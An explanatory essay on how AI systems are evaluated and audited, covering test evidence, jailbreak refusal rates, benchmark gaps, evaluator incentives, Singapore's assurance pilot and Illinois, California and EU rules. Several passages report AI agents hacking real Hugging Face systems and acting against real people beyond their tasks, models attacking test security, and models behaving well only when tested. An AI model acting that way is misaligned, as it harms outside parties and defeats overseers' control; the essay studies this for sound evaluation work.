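A model's success is strong evidence of danger in every row, but its failure is reassuring only in the second. In the third row, the evaluator tests the named task properly, but the result is about as uninformative as that of a badly run test. Better prompts can't fix this because the harmful task is missing from the list.

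Success can also be weak evidence if f, the share of harmless models that pass the test, is high. If f were 20%, success under weak elicitation would raise the probability of danger only from 20% to 38%. The biology knowledge tests may have this problem, since a model can pass them without being much help to a novice. Passing a named task is good evidence of danger only if the task includes the steps that make the real harm difficult.

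A model's failure at a harmful task is more convincing evidence that it can't do the task when evaluators have tried as hard as a real attacker would, and when the model fails at a step that every way of doing the task requires. Evaluators also need enough runs, because by the 3/n rule, 20 failures in 20 runs are still compatible with a success rate of about 15%.

A developer can also grant that a model is capable of harm but argue that its safeguards will prevent it, which is a different claim and needs its own evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts against Astra at that refusal rate, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 59%. Refusal is only one of OpenAI's safeguards, and others could stop the attacker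 after the first few attempts, so an evaluator needs to test them together.

### Harm outside the assigned task

Any list of harmful tasks leaves out some dangers, sometimes on purpose. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agrees that persuasion partly needs a response from society but doesn't think that excuses OpenAI from dealing with it.

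Other dangers come from actions the user did not ask for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their assigned task was to develop attacks inside the test environment, so a grader who checked only that task would have missed the harm.

OpenAI then turned this kind of behaviour into a named task. It gave models the hardest problems from the same test and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These results are useful evidence about one behaviour, but OpenAI knew to test for it only because the behaviour had already caused harm.

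Broad behavioural testing can find problems earlier. Evaluators give a system many kinds of work and look for any misbehaviour, including kinds nobody predicted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users, misbehaves in realistic workplaces or communicates with other agents when it shouldn't. OpenAI also replayed a simulation of its staff's coding work to forecast how the model would misbehave in use.

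A broad test of the invoice agent might reveal that it emails suppliers to ask for missing order numbers. The specification doesn't forbid this, and the manager may like it, but she would want to know about it before a supplier replied with confidential prices.

Broad tests can also miss harmful behaviour. If a system does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 3,000 tasks will miss it about three times out of four. When the behaviour does occur, someone reading the records has to recognise it as harmful. A model may also behave well only because it is being tested, which OpenAI checks for separately.

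Realistic tests can also cause harm. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further and recommends training the most advanced models without live internet access.

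These precautions make sense, but they make it less reassuring when a model fails a test. A model that can't carry out an attack in a sealed environment might manage it with the online tools that a criminal would have. Evaluators can copy some of those tools into the sealed environment, but each takes time to build, and evaluators may leave out one that the attack needs.

### Assistants whose users can't check them

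Many of the harms an ordinary office faces will come from mistakes that its staff don't notice. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, examine whether benchmarks for alignment would reveal this kind of problem. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model, S is its harness and user interface, and C is the context, including the users and whoever oversees the work. For example, testing only the model can't show the difference between two medical assistants that share it if only one has to ask about allergies before answering.

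Two outside coders rated 16 benchmarks on eight dimensions, giving 0 for absent, 1 for partly covered and 2 for explicitly measured. The dimensions were:

- clarifying unclear requests
- user control over how the system reaches an answer
- help for the user in checking the answer
- memory of earlier parts of the conversation
- shared understanding
- the effort of correcting misunderstandings
- adaptation to the individual user
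- realistic workflows.

All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for helping users check the answer, and 15 scored 0 for user control. The exception, τ-bench, which tests agents that must follow a company's policies, scored only 1. The coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87.

WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations, but it grades a single response at a time and scored 0 on six of the eight dimensions. Four other benchmarks test interaction more directly, but each covers a different part of it.

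The zeros show what the benchmarks don't measure, so an assistant might be very good at helping users check answers and get no credit for it. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the benchmarks and the dimensions themselves, and they accept that researchers from another field would have chosen different ones. A critic could add that companies already learn from usage data how their products perform. The researchers reply that clicks and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company's goals, which may not include helping users catch its mistakes.

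They also ran a small experiment to see whether the missing measurements would matter, using 180 conversations across three models, each in four harnesses. A harness designed to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for providing that help from 0.42 to 2, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every harness. Each combination had only about 15 conversations, and GPT-4o is a much older model, but the result suggests that a safeguard that works with one model may not work with another.

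The clerk who takes the invoice agent's doubtful cases needs this kind of help. The office could require every flag to show the invoice and the order side by side with the difference marked. It could test this by planting errors, as with her payment checks, and comparing how many mistaken flags she catches when she sees both documents and when she sees only the agent's written reason.

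## Who names the tasks and who checks the evaluator

The vendor, the finance manager and the clerks could each propose tests for the invoice agent, and each has a reason to prefer different ones. Any of them could influence the decision through that choice without falsifying a result. The earlier test of 400 invoices, for example, already contains figures that support very different views of the agent.

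| Who names the task | Task | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Typed invoices that agree with the order | 0 of 140 (0%) |
| A company that sells handwriting samples for training | Handwritten invoices | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| A manager who has already decided to buy | A normal month, with handwritten invoices left to the clerks | 0.75% of invoices |
| A critic | Repeats of paid invoices | 5 of 20 (25%) |
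| An outside evaluator | A normal month | 1.75% of invoices |

All five figures are correct. The office's limit is 1%, so the agent passes two of these tasks and fails the other three.

### What each party stands to gain

The vendor obviously wants its system to do well, but companies that sell training data, such as Mercor and the firms behind GDPx's tasks, gain from finding weaknesses. A buyer can also be biased, since a failed trial would embarrass a manager who has told her directors that the agent will save a clerk's salary. A critic may be a rival vendor or a clerk worried about losing his job.

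Their proposals are still useful. The critic is right that the agent often pays repeats, and the manager would want to know this even if the critic works for a competitor. But one party's task is not the whole job, so an evaluator can collect tasks from all the parties and weight the results to match a normal month.

An independent evaluator, who doesn't gain from a favourable result, is the natural person to do this. But they may lack access to the agent, which the vendor controls, as well as the clerks' knowledge of the job and the money to pay for the work.

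Money is the hardest of these influences to separate from the result. Suppose a vendor pays an evaluator $20,000 a year and has a 90% chance of renewing the contract after a pass, but only 50% after a fail. This year's fee is the same either way, but a fail lowers the evaluator's expected fee next year by $8,000.

### Safeguards and their limits

If the evaluator publishes the specification and the thresholds before the run, nobody can change the thresholds afterwards to fit the result. Clerks and suppliers can also object while changes are still easy to make. But publishing early does not make a badly chosen task any better.

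Holding back some of the tasks prevents the vendor from tuning the agent to the test. The office could give the vendor 50 sample invoices and keep the other 350 secret. If the agent does much better on the 50, the vendor has probably tuned it to them, or they were easier. But outsiders can't criticise invoices they haven't seen, so at least one other team should see the secret ones.

Practitioners on the panel catch tasks that make no sense for the job and grading rules that reject good work, such as a rule that ignores freight charges. The office's own clerks have a stake in the outcome, so the panel should include someone who does the same work elsewhere.

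A fee that doesn't depend on the result rules out the most direct way of buying a verdict, but the evaluator in the example above could still favor the vendor in the hope of having its contract renewed. A contract for several years would weaken that incentive, and so would having customers, rather than the vendor, choose the evaluator.

A second team can catch careless or generous grading by regrading a sample of the work. Suppose the first team wrongly approved 20 of 400 payments. A second team that regrades 40 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the first team wrongly approved only four, the chance falls to about a third, so a small sample is likely to reveal frequent errors but can easily miss rare ones. Regrading also can't show whether the first team picked easy invoices, so the second team has to draw some invoices of its own to check that.

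The evaluator should publish failures and list the tasks that were left out. Otherwise a vendor can run many trials and advertise only the best one. An agent that makes wrong payments on 1% of invoices has about a 5% chance of processing 300 invoices without one. If the vendor runs ten such trials with different customers, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one perfect result.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

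In a Singapore scheme, outside firms tested AI systems and the deployers chose what to test. The scheme was run by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) describes how, from February 2025, the scheme brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States.

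The applications included an airport chatbot, a hospital tool that summarises medical reports and an assistant for anti-money-laundering staff. Sixteen of the 17 were live, although seven had only a limited group of users. In 12 of them, a person checked or acted on the output.

The foundation required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. It also wanted technical tests rather than a review of the deployer's procedures. Some deployers and testers joined in pairs, and the foundation matched the others.

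Each deployer listed the risks that mattered most to it, and the pair then tested some of them. Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common concern, followed by breaches of existing regulations and harmful content. Concerns depended heavily on context. A company with a customer service chatbot in Malaysia worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities, while one that screens job candidates worried about bias by sex and race.

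The pairs narrowed their lists in two ways. PwC and Standard Chartered, a bank that uses AI to draft emails for its wealth managers, started from a comprehensive list of AI risks and rated how much each mattered. The testers of Changi Airport's chatbot started from what mattered to the airport and the people affected. AI Verify Foundation found the second way faster but warned that a deployer might have to justify its choices later. The first way also makes it harder for a deployer to avoid an awkward risk, because somebody has to rate the risk as unimportant before leaving it out.

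Testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. They mostly built test cases specific to each application to check, for example, whether a chatbot answered correctly from a company's own documents. This is some evidence that practitioners find general benchmarks of little use for such questions, though the foundation set up the pilot specifically to test applications.

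Choosing the right measure takes someone who knows the job. Changi General Hospital has a tool that summarises reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. A standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, but a colonoscopy summary that gets the number of polyps wrong may be worthless even if the rest is correct. The hospital designated a doctor to work with the testing firm, Softserve, which added two checks to its score for the final output. It compared the facts the tool had extracted with the correct ones, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. When a recommendation is wrong, these checks let a tester tell whether the tool misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

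Testers also had to agree on what their measures meant. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source supports everything in the output, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the invoice agent wrote a note telling a clerk that a supplier had moved to Chicago, and the records didn't mention a move, the note would fail under the first definition and pass under the second.

### What proved hard

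Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or making suitable test data. The hospital had past records, but someone had to annotate them before automated tests could use them. Many other deployers had few past cases, so testers used language models to write realistic questions.

In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing, sometimes by limiting access to the application itself. Four pairs needed more expert time than they could easily get, and three had trouble because the same input produced different results. Testing firms also didn't want to reveal too much about their own methods, which makes their work harder for others to check.

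Deciding what to test took so much of the schedule that most pairs ran only a few hundred test cases. Many spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 independent cases without a failure. That may be fine for an internal search tool but not for a tool that recommends follow-up care.

The pilot report contains an error that a second team might have caught. In a guest article, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, estimates that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that happens 0.01% of the time. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 of them give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure. It would take about 92,000 to reach 99.99%. A client that relied on the lower figure would be much too confident after a test that found no failures.

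The foundation and IMDA didn't ask for the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, and it let the organisers concentrate on methods. But as a result, the public doesn't know how many applications failed, and nobody can use the pilot to find out whether such tests predict later errors. The pilot also provides little evidence on whether two testers would reach the same verdict. Two firms tested the airport's chatbot, but in different ways. PRISM Eval tried to provoke harmful answers, while Guardrails AI simulated many kinds of user.

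### From pilot to accreditation

The follow-up scheme, an open-ended version of the pilot, started on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The Edge Singapore reports that the scheme has tested 30 applications.

Results remain confidential under the sandbox too. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) asks participants to publish some details, including the risks they considered, how they designed the tests and which thresholds separated good results from bad. Readers can therefore judge whether a test was sensible without learning whether the application passed it. Testers may use the sandbox to win business. The foundation was working on partial funding for their fees, but the money would go to the deployer, so the deployer remains the tester's customer. Applications don't receive a certificate for taking part.

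AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot wanted common standards under which two testers would reach the same outcome on the same system. That would require the testers to work from the same specification, since two competent firms can easily disagree if one tests ordinary questions and the other tests attacks. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, Enterprise Singapore expects the standard to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

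Participants also suggested accrediting the testers. Singapore announced a programme to do this in May 2026 and planned to launch it by the third quarter, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The Edge Singapore reports that firms will have to show that they are technically competent, financially sound, ready to operate and able to deliver what they promise. Sound finances may also help with independence, because a firm that is short of money has more reason to avoid upsetting a client. Six of the seven firms that expressed early interest had been testers in the pilot.

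Accreditation can keep out incompetent testers, but a competent tester can still test the wrong task. The criteria reported so far don't cover who chooses the risks.

### Illinois and its annual audits

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year.

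The Act contains several of the safeguards described above. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise and access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

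The auditor judges the developer's procedures. Each developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in that framework. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to name a deployment task or run the model on one.

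Suppose a developer's framework calls for testing whether a model could help someone make a virus, and the developer uses a biology quiz as the test. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the quiz, reviewed the result before release and published a summary. The developer could pass this part of the audit even if the quiz were a poor guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

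Audits of procedures are still useful because an auditor with access to internal documents might discover that a developer ignored a bad result, which an outsider who only tests the model can't do. Developers also have to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so readers can see when a company has done all the testing itself.

The audit requirement might not last until 2028 in its present form. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the requirement makes the Illinois law more exposed to a federal challenge than California's and New York's laws. The Act also lets developers comply by following equivalent federal rules, if Illinois designates any, but those rules would have to require independent audits too.

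### California's two laws

California Governor Newsom approved two laws regulating evaluators, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. MLex (2026) describes them as a first step towards future audit requirements.

SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set out how an auditor can become a designated "independent verification organization". Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Of the three state laws, this one comes closest to addressing how an evaluator chooses its tests, but an applicant could propose general benchmarks without naming any deployment task. The law bans payment that depends on the result and requires these organisations to report funding changes relevant to their independence.

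No company has to hire an auditor. A company might still hire one because a court hearing a claim of harm can take into account that an audit followed a recognised standard. The audit doesn't settle the case, however.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law. Like the Illinois audits, these concern compliance, and the auditor doesn't have to name a deployment task.

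The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor can't audit a system that it helped to design or operate. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a responsible position at the company in the work being audited. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

Lawmakers weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier drafts banned this for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bans auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company next year may still hesitate to write a harsh report.

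The audit report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, along with important gaps in the evidence or access. This would expose an audit that skipped the difficult parts, but only to those who see the report. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

### The European Commission and the developers' pledges

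The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

These experts work for the Commission, so they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. They can also test the model itself instead of only reviewing procedures. The Act doesn't oblige them to name a deployment task, and a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose from which to derive one. They could instead name a harmful task, such as an attack on a company's network. But the Commission doesn't have to use this power, so a developer and its customers can't assume that an evaluation will take place.

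In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Both commitments are voluntary. They address the lack of access that hampered testers in Singapore. Embedded evaluators may also hear about a problem before it appears in any document.

The pledges are about access, so an embedded evaluator could test named tasks or only observe whether the company follows its own procedures. To be a real check, the evaluator would need the right to choose some tasks without the company's approval, enough computing power to run them, and the right to publish a failure even if the company objects.
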